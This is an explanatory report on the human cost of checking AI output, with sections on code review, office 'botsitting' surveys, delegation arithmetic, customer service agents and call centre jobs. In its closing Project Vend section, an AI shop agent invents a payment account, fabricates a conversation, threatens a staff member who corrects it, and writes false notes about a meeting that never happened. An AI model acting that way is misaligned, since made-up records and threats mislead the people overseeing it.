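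Reviewing a random sample of changes is better for measuring quality than for preventing outages. If 4% of the team's 50 daily changes are faulty, even perfect reviewers who read a random half would miss one faulty change a day on average. After 20 days they would have read 500 changes and found about 20 faults, enough to estimate the fault rate at roughly 2% to 6%. The team could then decide whether a type of change needs more review. Sampling suits changes that are easy to reverse, but not changes such as deleting a database.

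Automatic review can examine all 50 changes, but it saves people's time only if they stop reading some of the ones it passes. If it flags one of the two faulty changes each day, the other goes live unread. Using one AI model to check another also risks what Nadella calls "nested black boxes", in which people can't see why either model produced its result. AWS is trying to rely less on such checks by combining AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check how a program behaves. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) presents this as a way to find rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. Such methods could make it safer to leave more code unread, but a program without bugs can still do something nobody wanted. They also wouldn't stop an agent from using a permission it should never have had.

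The best combination for this team is probably automatic review of every change, two reviewers for each of the ten riskiest, and one reviewer for each of five others chosen at random, which uses all 25 reviews. The team could also submit fewer changes. Amazon had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI, and developers who get credit for using it have a reason to submit five changes when two would be enough. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November the company revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use.

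## Office workers who check AI output

A developer can run an agent's program to see whether it works, but an analyst who asks an agent for a market summary usually has to read it, open its sources and judge whether the conclusions follow. Nearly all the evidence on how long this takes comes from people's own estimates in surveys.

### Glean's survey of "botsitting"

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees who do most of their work on a computer. Half were in the United States, a quarter in Britain and a quarter in Australia. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) calls the work of making AI usable "botsitting". Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on it.

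| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 |
| Checking its output | 2.2 |
| Finding and fixing what went wrong | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as later clean-up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

Office workers spent roughly 17 hours a week with AI. Checking its output took 37% of that time, using it to produce work took 36%, and learning the tools and building agents took the other 27%.

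One consultant signed up for a scheduling agent called Leo to avoid arranging his own meetings, but he then had to learn how to phrase requests, block out lunch and travel time so that Leo wouldn't book over them, and reintroduce Leo in every new email thread. When Leo sent an important client three duplicate invitations, the consultant spent the rest of the day apologising. After a year, most of Leo's users trusted it only with low-stakes meetings.

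Hinds and colleagues report that 41% of respondents said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. The share was 54% among heavy users, who use AI for at least half of their working time, and 24% among light users. Heavy users deliver more AI-generated work, so they have more chances to do this even if they are just as careful with each piece. The paper's headline figure of 69% for people who cut corners with AI includes those who use tools their employer hasn't approved, and some of them may check their work thoroughly.

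Respondents also credited AI with saving them about 11 hours a week. This figure may not be comparable with the 6.4 hours, so the net saving may not be 4.6 hours. Respondents said that AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a press release, likewise describes the saving as over a quarter of the working week. Glean may therefore have converted a share of output into hours. If so, the 11 hours estimate how long the automated work used to take, and all the time people now spend on that work with AI should be subtracted to find the net saving.

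Tom Crick, a co-author of a journal article about botsitting, advises caution about the 6.4 hours too, because they depend on people's memories and on how each person classifies their work, and so aren't measured working time (Crick, 2026, *Botsitting*). Hinds and colleagues attribute much of the burden to AI tools that lack a company's internal context, and their advice includes investing in platforms that supply it. Glean has a commercial interest in that diagnosis.

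Crick would reserve the word "botsitting" for unplanned work. An employer can design oversight into a process, with named reviewers and time set aside, and botsitting is the extra work employees have to do when that design is incomplete. Glean's hours include both kinds of work. Some of this work is valuable, as when a specialist catches an important error. In Glean's survey, people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the least benefit. They were also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% compared with 64%). An employer who simply tried to cut the 6.4 hours could end up with more errors.

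### "AI brain fry"

Overseeing AI can be tiring as well as slow. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 full-time US employees of large companies for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

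The survey also compared people whose AI work required a lot of oversight with people whose AI work required little. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight and an agent completing administrative tasks as one of low oversight. People with high oversight demands reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. An agent that nobody checks would presumably count as low oversight, so some of the less tired respondents may have been checking less than they should.

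UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* reports that people who had experienced brain fry made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than people who hadn't, and had 33% more decision fatigue. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. These figures don't show that oversight causes errors, because people can also get brain fry from using AI heavily without checking much of its output.

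A survey taken at one time can't establish what causes what. An overworked employee may feel exhausted, make mistakes and have a lot of AI output to check, all because of the same deadline. Respondents said they were most productive with three AI tools and less so with four or more, which could mean that a fourth tool overloads people. But 60% of the AI users in Glean's survey reran prompts in several tools because the first output wasn't good enough, so unproductive work may lead people to use more tools.

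The wording of the question is another weakness. Anyone who answers yes has already accepted that AI caused their fatigue, and "ever" includes a single bad afternoon. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* adds that all the data are self-reported, that the problem may fade as people get used to the tools, and that BCG sells advice on adopting AI. Even the errors are ones that people remember making, whereas Anthropic's study of approval fatigue counted the dangerous commands that testers missed.

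People in the survey who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, so the survey doesn't suggest that AI is tiring in general. Rates of brain fry also varied widely, from 26% in marketing to 6% in legal departments. Lawyers read closely for a living, so their low rate means either that they use AI less or that checking text is not exhausting in itself.

### Watching people instead of asking them

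No published study seems to have logged how long office workers spend checking AI output. Such a log would be valuable because people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. The log would also be hard to make, since a screen recording can show that someone has a document open but not whether they are checking it.

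The nearest substitute is a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, summarised in Mindful Leader's *The Cost of AI* (2026). From April to December 2025, they spent two days a week at a US technology company with about 200 employees and closely observed 40 people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. People took on more work without the company telling them to, although the researchers had expected AI to free up time. Some of this work had belonged to colleagues in other roles, as when designers began writing copy and product managers began mocking up interfaces. People also ran several agents in parallel and revived tasks they had long put off, so they were constantly switching between tasks and checking results.

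The finding comes from one company, with no comparison group, and the employees there were probably keener on AI than most. Ranganathan is also an author of Glean's report, so the two sources aren't entirely independent. But the finding could help explain how people can save time on individual tasks and still feel busier.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a person could do a task in t minutes. Delegating it to an agent takes s minutes of instruction and v minutes of checking. A share p of the results are acceptable as delivered, and each of the others takes r minutes to repair. On average, delegation saves time when

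s + v + (1 − p)r < t.

All of these are minutes of the person's time. The agent's running time doesn't count as long as the person can do something else while it runs.

Suppose an office worker could write a report in an hour, or delegate it to an agent by spending 5 minutes on instructions, 15 on checking the result and, if it isn't acceptable, 50 on repairing it. If 70% of the results are acceptable, delegating takes 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 50 = 35 minutes of the worker's time on average and saves 25. If only 30% are acceptable, it takes 55 minutes and saves 5. The break-even point is 20%, so even an agent that usually fails can save time if instructing it and checking its work are quick.

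Delegating to a model is less likely to save time on short tasks. Hinds and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who could write a function in eight minutes but would need twelve to prompt a model to write it. She would lose time even if every result were perfect.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to learn the tools and build agents, which Glean's respondents put at nearly five hours a week. If delegating a report saves 25 minutes, a person would have to delegate about 11 reports a week to recover that time. The formula also assumes that the person would otherwise have done the task. The designers who began writing copy had not written it before, so each task they delegated added work to their week, even if it saved a copywriter time.

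Suppose now that the check catches 80% of faults instead of all of them, and that each missed fault later adds 200 minutes of work because somebody has to trace a wrong figure through several documents. The table shows the average time in minutes when 70% of results are acceptable, assuming that the person working alone would make no mistakes.

| | Do it alone | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
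|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructing the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Repairing the faults found | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Cost so far** | **60** | **32** | **5** |
| Later cost of missed faults | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| **Full cost** | **60** | **44** | **65** |

Skipping the check appears to save 55 minutes but actually loses five. The person who skipped it may never find out, because a colleague often has to do the corrections later. In Glean's survey, 77% of respondents had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month. Managers and executives report larger time savings than other staff. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 8,989 regular AI users, 60% of leaders said they saved at least a workday a week, compared with 42% of office staff who don't manage anyone. This may be partly because leaders can pass doubtful work to someone else to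 check, though AI may also be better suited to leaders' work.

The result depends heavily on the 200-minute figure. If f is the average time lost to a missed fault and c is the share of faults that the check catches, checking saves time when (1 − p) × c × (f − r) is greater than v. In this example, f has to exceed about 113 minutes. Glean's respondents put the average clean-up at around 20 minutes, in which case it would be quicker to skip the check and fix problems as they came up. But a few very slow repairs can raise the average a lot. If one missed fault in 50 takes 5,000 minutes to fix, or about two weeks' work, and the rest take 20, the average rises to about 120 minutes and checking saves time again. Someone who has skipped checks for months without trouble may not yet have had a fault that takes that long to fix.

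### Tests of professional work

A worker needs some idea of p before deciding what to delegate, and OpenAI's GDPval benchmark might seem to provide one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses representative work supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, drawn from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The best models of the time were approaching the experts in quality. The paper also analysed whether models with human oversight could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than unaided experts, which is the same comparison as the formula above, with money added.

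The models in the 2025 results are now far out of date, and OpenAI hasn't consistently updated the results. According to an EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's test scores (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result for that model, which dots launched on.

Newer tests by other organisations suggest that current models still need supervision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried these two models and four others on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers 11 demanding fields, such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12% at the start of November, and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month.

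If only 12% of results were acceptable in the one-hour example, delegation would take 64 minutes, slightly longer than doing the task by hand. But a benchmark score is a poor substitute for p. GDPx uses hard tasks to distinguish between the best models, and most office work is easier. A failed result may also need little repair. If r were 10 minutes instead of 50, delegation would take only 29 minutes, even if p were 12%.

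Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few valuable fields. That is a good reason to prefer GDPx for tracking the most advanced models. An office manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from GDPval's broader selection, if it were current, and even more from recording how many of the team's next 50 delegated tasks needed correcting.

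### Verification as the scarce input

As models improve, p rises and repairs become rarer, but someone still has to check the output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this checking will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. Catalini and colleagues think this is why the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Agents now take on longer and riskier work, so the gap between what they can do and what people can afford to verify is widening.

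Even if the agent never made a mistake, a report that once took an hour would still take someone 20 minutes to instruct the agent and check the result. A person could therefore produce at most three times as many reports as before. Without the check, they could produce twelve times as many, so a company that keeps checking will look slow beside one that doesn't.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that skipping the check can be rational for a company even when it is bad for everyone else. Suppose that 98% of the reports are acceptable and each missed fault wastes 5,000 minutes, a tenth of them the company's and the rest its customers'. If the check still catches 80% of faults, the company spends an average of about 23 minutes per report with the check and 15 without it, so dropping it saves the company time. When the customers' time is included, the average is about 41 minutes with the check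 and 105 without. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that would make companies bear more of these losses.

Their paper is a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on verification staying expensive, which isn't true for all work. Software can match an invoice against a ledger for almost nothing, and Claude Code's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the two systems can share blind spots. Their objection is strongest where errors take a long time to show, as in strategic advice, because nobody can measure how much the automatic check misses. For routine work with quick feedback, verification may become cheap too.

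There may also be fewer people who can verify AI output. The worry that junior developers will miss out on training applies to entry-level office work in general, and Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Employers also reward senior staff for writing down what they know, and those records can be used to train the systems that replace them.

### Is supervising agents management?

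Catalini and colleagues expect people to direct agents, verify their results and take responsibility for them. This is a lot like a manager's job. Someone who delegates a market summary to an agent has to assign the work, explain what a good result looks like, decide how closely to check it and judge what comes back, just as a manager does.

Managers also motivate people, settle disputes between them and help them develop. An agent doesn't need encouragement or career advice. It can store corrections as notes, but it doesn't grow into a job as a junior analyst does, and large improvements usually come from a new model or better instructions. Hinds and colleagues compare Leo to a direct report who needed constant coaching and "never really learned the job". But they also cite an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that middle managers spend less than 30% of their time leading people.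 Most of the rest goes on administration and their own tasks, so supervising agents may be closer to managers' actual daily work than to the job they are supposed to do.

The two jobs also differ in how much one person can supervise. According to MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026), the average American manager now directly supervises 12 people. This is possible because employees check most of their own work and the manager sees only some of it. Someone who spends 35 minutes on each delegated report, as in the example above, can check 12 reports in a seven-hour day. A single agent that produced a report every 35 minutes would take up all of that person's time. The number of agents a person supervises is therefore a poor measure of the burden without knowing how much of the agents' output the person checks.

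Calling an agent an employee may weaken oversight. Hinds and colleagues describe a BCG experiment in which people felt less accountable for the AI's output, and reviewed it less carefully, when the researchers presented it as an employee instead of a tool. This supports Peli de Halleux's objection to treating agents as teammates. But in Glean's survey, people who thought of AI as a tool were 26% more likely to give up after a poor result. The two findings are compatible, because someone can try harder to get a good answer from a "teammate" and then trust it too readily. The experiment is stronger evidence about checking, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

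### Pay for managing agents

Employers have long tied managers' salaries to how many people they manage. Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, asks what happens when they manage AI agents instead. There is little evidence yet on how employers are setting pay for this work. In Glean's survey, 84% of people at the companies that had gained most from AI said their employer formally rewarded AI skills, compared with 48% at other companies, but those skills include writing prompts as well as supervising agents. Microsoft expects every employee to become an "agent boss", so the title alone would not be a reason to pay some employees more than others.

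Managers of agents could arguably be paid less than managers of people, because agents don't resign, quarrel or need career advice. But a person with several agents may be responsible for as much work as a department used to produce, which is an argument for higher pay. Catalini and colleagues predict that pay will fall for work that is easy to measure, however much training it requires, and that more of the rewards will go to people who accept liability for what machines produce. On that view, a manager's pay should depend on what could go wrong and who answers for it, not on the number of agents.

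Paying people by the number of agents would also be easy to exploit, since starting another agent takes far less effort than hiring someone. Until early 2026, Meta employees competed on an internal leaderboard that ranked them by how many tokens (small units of text) their AI tools processed. Hinds and colleagues quote an engineer at a large technology company who admitted having AI build prototypes he planned to throw away, just to raise his count. A manager paid per agent would have a similar incentive to start unnecessary agents, and each one would leave less time to check the others.

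## Customer service when an agent answers first

Companies have used AI in customer service both as a tool and as an agent, so the two can be compared in the same job. As a tool, AI suggests a reply and a support worker decides whether to send it. As an agent, it replies to the customer directly, and people mainly see the cases it escalates to them. Call centres also call their human staff "agents", so a company that says its AI does the work of 700 agents means 700 people.

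### When AI only suggests the reply

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that took about 40 minutes on average. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's early GPT models. Its developer had trained it on past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer. The assistant followed each chat, suggesting replies and linking to technical documents without being asked, so it wasn't strictly an on-demand tool. But nothing reached a customer unless a worker sent it.

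The company could train only a few people at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers compare workers who had it with colleagues who didn't yet. The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most, at about 30%. With the assistant, people two months into the job did as well as people with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. The assistant was trained on the work of people like them, so they probably had little to learn from it. They still followed its suggestions more often over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this could also harm later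 versions of the AI, which would have fewer original expert answers to learn from.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with support workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The highest-performing fifth of workers followed the AI's suggestions 18% of the time, compared with 39% for the lowest-performing fifth.

This kind of tool adds little oversight work. The worker has already read the customer's messages and would have to write a reply anyway, so checking a suggested one takes seconds. The tool also seems to have taught workers something, because they still did better during outages than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is more encouraging than Bainbridge's account of skill among operators who only monitor, perhaps because these workers were still doing the job themselves.

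### Klarna's assistant and the return of human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began letting an AI assistant answer customers directly in early 2024. The assistant answers questions in more than 35 languages and manages refunds and returns. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time staff and matched human staff on customer satisfaction. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

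The figure of 700 is low for 2.3 million chats in a month. Each person would have to handle nearly 3,300 chats, which leaves about three minutes per chat. If every chat had taken a person 11 minutes, Klarna would have needed more than 2,600 people. The figures are consistent if staff used to handle several chats at once, or if the assistant took mostly short ones.

Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries and credited more accurate answers. It didn't give the underlying rate, so the drop could be from 40% of contacts to 30% or from 4% to 3%. TechRadar suggested that the decline could partly reflect people's reluctance to deal with a chatbot. Customers who give up after a wrong answer also don't write again, so they count as successes on this measure. Klarna's announcements don't include the rate of wrong answers or how many customers started with the assistant but ended up with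 a person.

In May 2025, Klarna turned back to human staff after laying off support workers and pausing hiring the year before, Customer Experience Dive reports. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human, and the company began recruiting what he called an "Uber type" workforce. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction hadn't fallen. Both could be right, because lower ratings on a small share of chats barely change the average. If one chat in ten is hard and ratings of those chats fall from 4 to 2 out of 5, the overall average drops by only 0.2.

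Klarna kept using the assistant. In May 2025, a spokesperson again said that it handled two-thirds of inquiries and had cut repeat issues by 25%, and added that response times had improved by 82%. The first-month drop from 11 minutes to 2 is also 82%, so the spokesperson may have been repeating the first-month results and not reporting a new measurement. In November, Klarna said the AI was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million.

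Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. Active users grew by 32% over that year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. The spending category is too broad to show how much of that fall the assistant caused. Klarna's total workforce has shrunk from about 5,500 to below 3,000, which Computer Weekly attributes to the company not replacing people who left.

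In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna, along with Ford, among companies that were rehiring people after AI fell short. The same month, Klarna gave a small group of users a new assistant that helps them shop, make bookings and manage returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026). Klarna is giving AI more to do even though it has restored customers' access to human staff.

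Salesforce, which sells an agent called Agentforce, made a larger cut. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people with AI agents. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the support staff to other departments. Staff numbers don't measure how many customers got a wrong answer or had to ask twice.

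### The work that remains

Suppose a company receives 1,000 contacts a day and support workers spend an average of 6 minutes on each, or 100 hours in all. An agent then resolves 70% of them. The remaining 300 are harder and take 10 minutes each, so people still work 50 hours a day, half as many as before.

The hard cases needn't have become any harder for this to happen. If they always took 10 minutes, the other 700 took a little over 4 minutes each, and the agent has simply taken the quick ones. In general, if the agent resolves a share q of contacts and the rest take k times as long as the old average, the share of labour saved is

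1 − (1 − q)k.

In the example, q is 0.7 and k is 10/6, which gives 0.5. A company that advertises only q leaves out k, which the calculation also needs.

The formula also assumes that every contact the agent closes is resolved and that the agent needs no upkeep. As with delegated office work, the saving depends on checking and repair as well as on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 5% of the 700 answers are wrong and those customers come back. Each return takes an employee 15 minutes, because they have to undo what the agent said or did before solving the original problem. The company also checks a tenth of the agent's answers and has one person maintain its instructions.

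| Daily work for people | Hours |
|---|---|
| 300 escalations at 10 minutes each | 50 |
| 35 wrong answers to put right at 15 minutes each | 8.75 |
| 70 answers to check at 3 minutes each | 3.5 |
| Maintaining the agent's instructions | 8 |
| **Total** | **70.25** |

The saving is now about 30%. At a company with 10,000 contacts a day it would be larger, because one person might still be enough to maintain the instructions.

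Somebody has to check a sample of the agent's answers because escalations don't reliably reveal its mistakes. An agent escalates a case when it recognises that the case is too difficult or when the customer insists on a person. It doesn't escalate when it is confident in a wrong answer, and the customer may not discover the mistake for weeks.

Keeping an agent's instructions up to date replaces part of what managers used to do. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers met each worker once a week and might explain a new bug or a change in tax rules. An agent needs the same news in writing. For example, customers might ask why they couldn't track employees' hours on business trips. Those with the premium version had a fault that needed fixing, while those with the standard version had to upgrade. If the company added the feature to the standard version and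 nobody updated the agent, it would keep telling customers to pay for an upgrade they didn't need. A misinformed worker would make the same mistake, but only with their own customers. Correcting the agent is also faster because one edit changes every later answer, so the job is more like adjusting a machine than coaching an employee.

The support workers who remain have no easy contacts between the hard ones. There is little direct evidence of how this affects them, but the way they are paid suggests one problem. Managers at the software company estimated that 20% to 40% of a typical support worker's pay came from bonuses, based mostly on chats handled per hour and the share resolved. In the example above, a worker who used to finish ten contacts an hour now finishes six and probably resolves a smaller share, so if the employer keeps its old targets, that worker earns less for working at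 least as hard.

Training also becomes harder, because agents first take over the contacts beginners can learn on, such as password resets. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact centre staff leave each year, so there are always many beginners. Some customers will also be angrier by the time they reach a person, because they have already explained the problem to an agent that couldn't solve it.

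A company could ease some of this by giving the people who handle escalations the older kind of assistant. In the study, the assistant helped most with relatively rare problems. When workers used it, customers were also politer and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer of the newer workers quit.

### Who gains, according to Ide and Talamàs

The suggestion tool helped beginners, while an agent takes over much of their work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) offers a general explanation of why the two have different effects. In its model, problems vary in difficulty, and each person can solve a share z of them. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems as they arise, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck.

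Help takes up the solver's time. If each question takes a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z)) workers.

Suppose workers can solve 80% of problems and take the rest to a solver, who spends a quarter as long on each question as a worker spends on a problem. Each worker then needs 5% of the solver's time, so the solver can support 20 workers. If the workers could solve only 60%, the solver could support ten. A solver who knows the answer to 95% of problems raises the team's success rate to 95%, and so can earn much more than by working alone.

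The next case adds AI that can work alone. Every copy has the same knowledge, and there is so much computing power that some copies have no human partner. A copy working alone solves 42.5% of problems, so it is worth 0.425 of a solved problem, and competition between companies sets its rent at that amount. A person with the same knowledge can't charge more than that, so their wage also falls to 0.425.

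The most knowledgeable people benefit because they can supervise as many cheap AI workers as they have time for. The least knowledgeable have to compete with AI for routine work. They also get help from less knowledgeable solvers, because the best ones have left to supervise AI. These new solvers take a smaller share of what the team earns, but that only partly makes up for the disadvantages if the AI is weak.

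The result changes if the AI can only give advice. It no longer competes for routine work, and its advice is free because computing power has no other use in the model. The least knowledgeable people can ask it instead of paying a human solver, and they keep the whole gain from the advice. The most knowledgeable people have no AI workers to supervise and have to compete with free advice.

The table shows the wages that follow from Ide and Talamàs's equations if knowledge is spread evenly through the population and h is one half. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

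| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI solves 42.5% of problems and can work alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| The same AI can only assist | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| AI solves 85% of problems and can work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| The same AI can only assist | 0.85 | 1.24 |

AI that works alone can benefit the least knowledgeable people. At 85%, it gives them better help than people did, and they earn more than they would without AI, though only half as much as they would if it could only assist. People whose knowledge is about the same as the AI's always lose from it. Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule restricting it to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

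The support-worker study fits the part of the model that covers AI that can only assist. The least skilled workers gained the most, the most skilled gained little, and customers asked for supervisors less often, as we would expect if AI were replacing some of the experts' help. But the study measured output at a single company and had no data on wages, which the model predicts.

Klarna fits the model less well, although Ide and Talamàs cite it as an example of AI that works alone. Simple questions went to the assistant and harder ones to people, as the model predicts. The model also implies that experienced staff become more valuable, but according to Leggett, Klarna laid off people with years of knowledge about the company and later had to recruit. The model also leaves out customers' preferences, and some customers may want to speak to a person even when the AI can answer their question.

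The main version of the model also assumes that there are always more problems than people and AI can handle, so nobody becomes unemployed. This assumption fits customer service poorly, because a support department gets only as many contacts as its customers make. In another version, Ide and Talamàs let computing power exceed the available work, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

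American payroll records resemble that version more than the main one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it, which is consistent with the model. But employers mainly responded by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less.

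### Call centre employment

Call centre employment has begun to fall worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009, and the most recent was the steepest.

The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing doesn't prove AI caused it, but a comparison within middle-income countries makes AI a likelier explanation. Call centre employment there moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't be the reason.

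Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of call centre workers in these countries who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more out of a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The model's prediction that weak AI pushes some workers into more expert roles therefore holds for only a small minority of them.

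The Philippines, where many foreign companies have their call centres, has so far avoided the decline. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that employment in the sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Meanwhile, major US companies cut thousands of support jobs at home.

Support jobs can fall globally while growing in the Philippines if companies are cutting them at home faster than they add them abroad. AI may encourage this move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The support-worker study found a small version of this effect, since the assistant improved workers' written English. Economists also point to the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently lowers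 its cost so much that total use rises. If answering a question becomes cheap, companies may offer help where they used to offer none.

Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, told Fortune that another reason for the growth may be that AI is not yet good enough to replace the workers. If so, the growth could end as agents improve. The chief executive of TaskUs, a call centre operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

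Outsourcing also makes job losses harder to see. When Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an offshore contract after introducing AI, hundreds of people lost their jobs without the bank recording a layoff of its own, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. A company that outsources its phone support can therefore replace those workers with AI and still truthfully say that none of its own employees lost their jobs to it.

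## Anthropic's agent-run shop

In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, to give a Claude agent the job of running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office at a profit. Unlike helping a customer or writing a piece of code, this job had no natural end point.

### One month with Claudius

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran the shop for about a month. It chose what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it could change prices in the checkout system directly. It also answered Slack messages from its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

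A month of orders and messages would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so Claudius kept notes, for example on its cash balance, and looked them up later.

People did all the physical work. Claudius could email Andon Labs to ask someone to restock the fridge, for an hourly fee. The customers were real, but Andon Labs played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

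The shop lost money under Claudius, the AI agent that ran it. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, quoted prices without checking its costs, and sold the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net value. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online.

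For a while, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. Employees also talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

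On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that an AI model can't do this, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting at which security explained that someone had altered it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, so the notes would have misled anyone who relied on them to find out what had happened. Claudius repeated the explanation to staff and went back to normal work. Anthropic couldn't work out what had triggered the episode.

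### Procedures and an AI manager

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December. Claudius now used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it could always see what it had paid for each item. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, and could collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. Anthropic also made it research the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before answering, which tended to make prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic.

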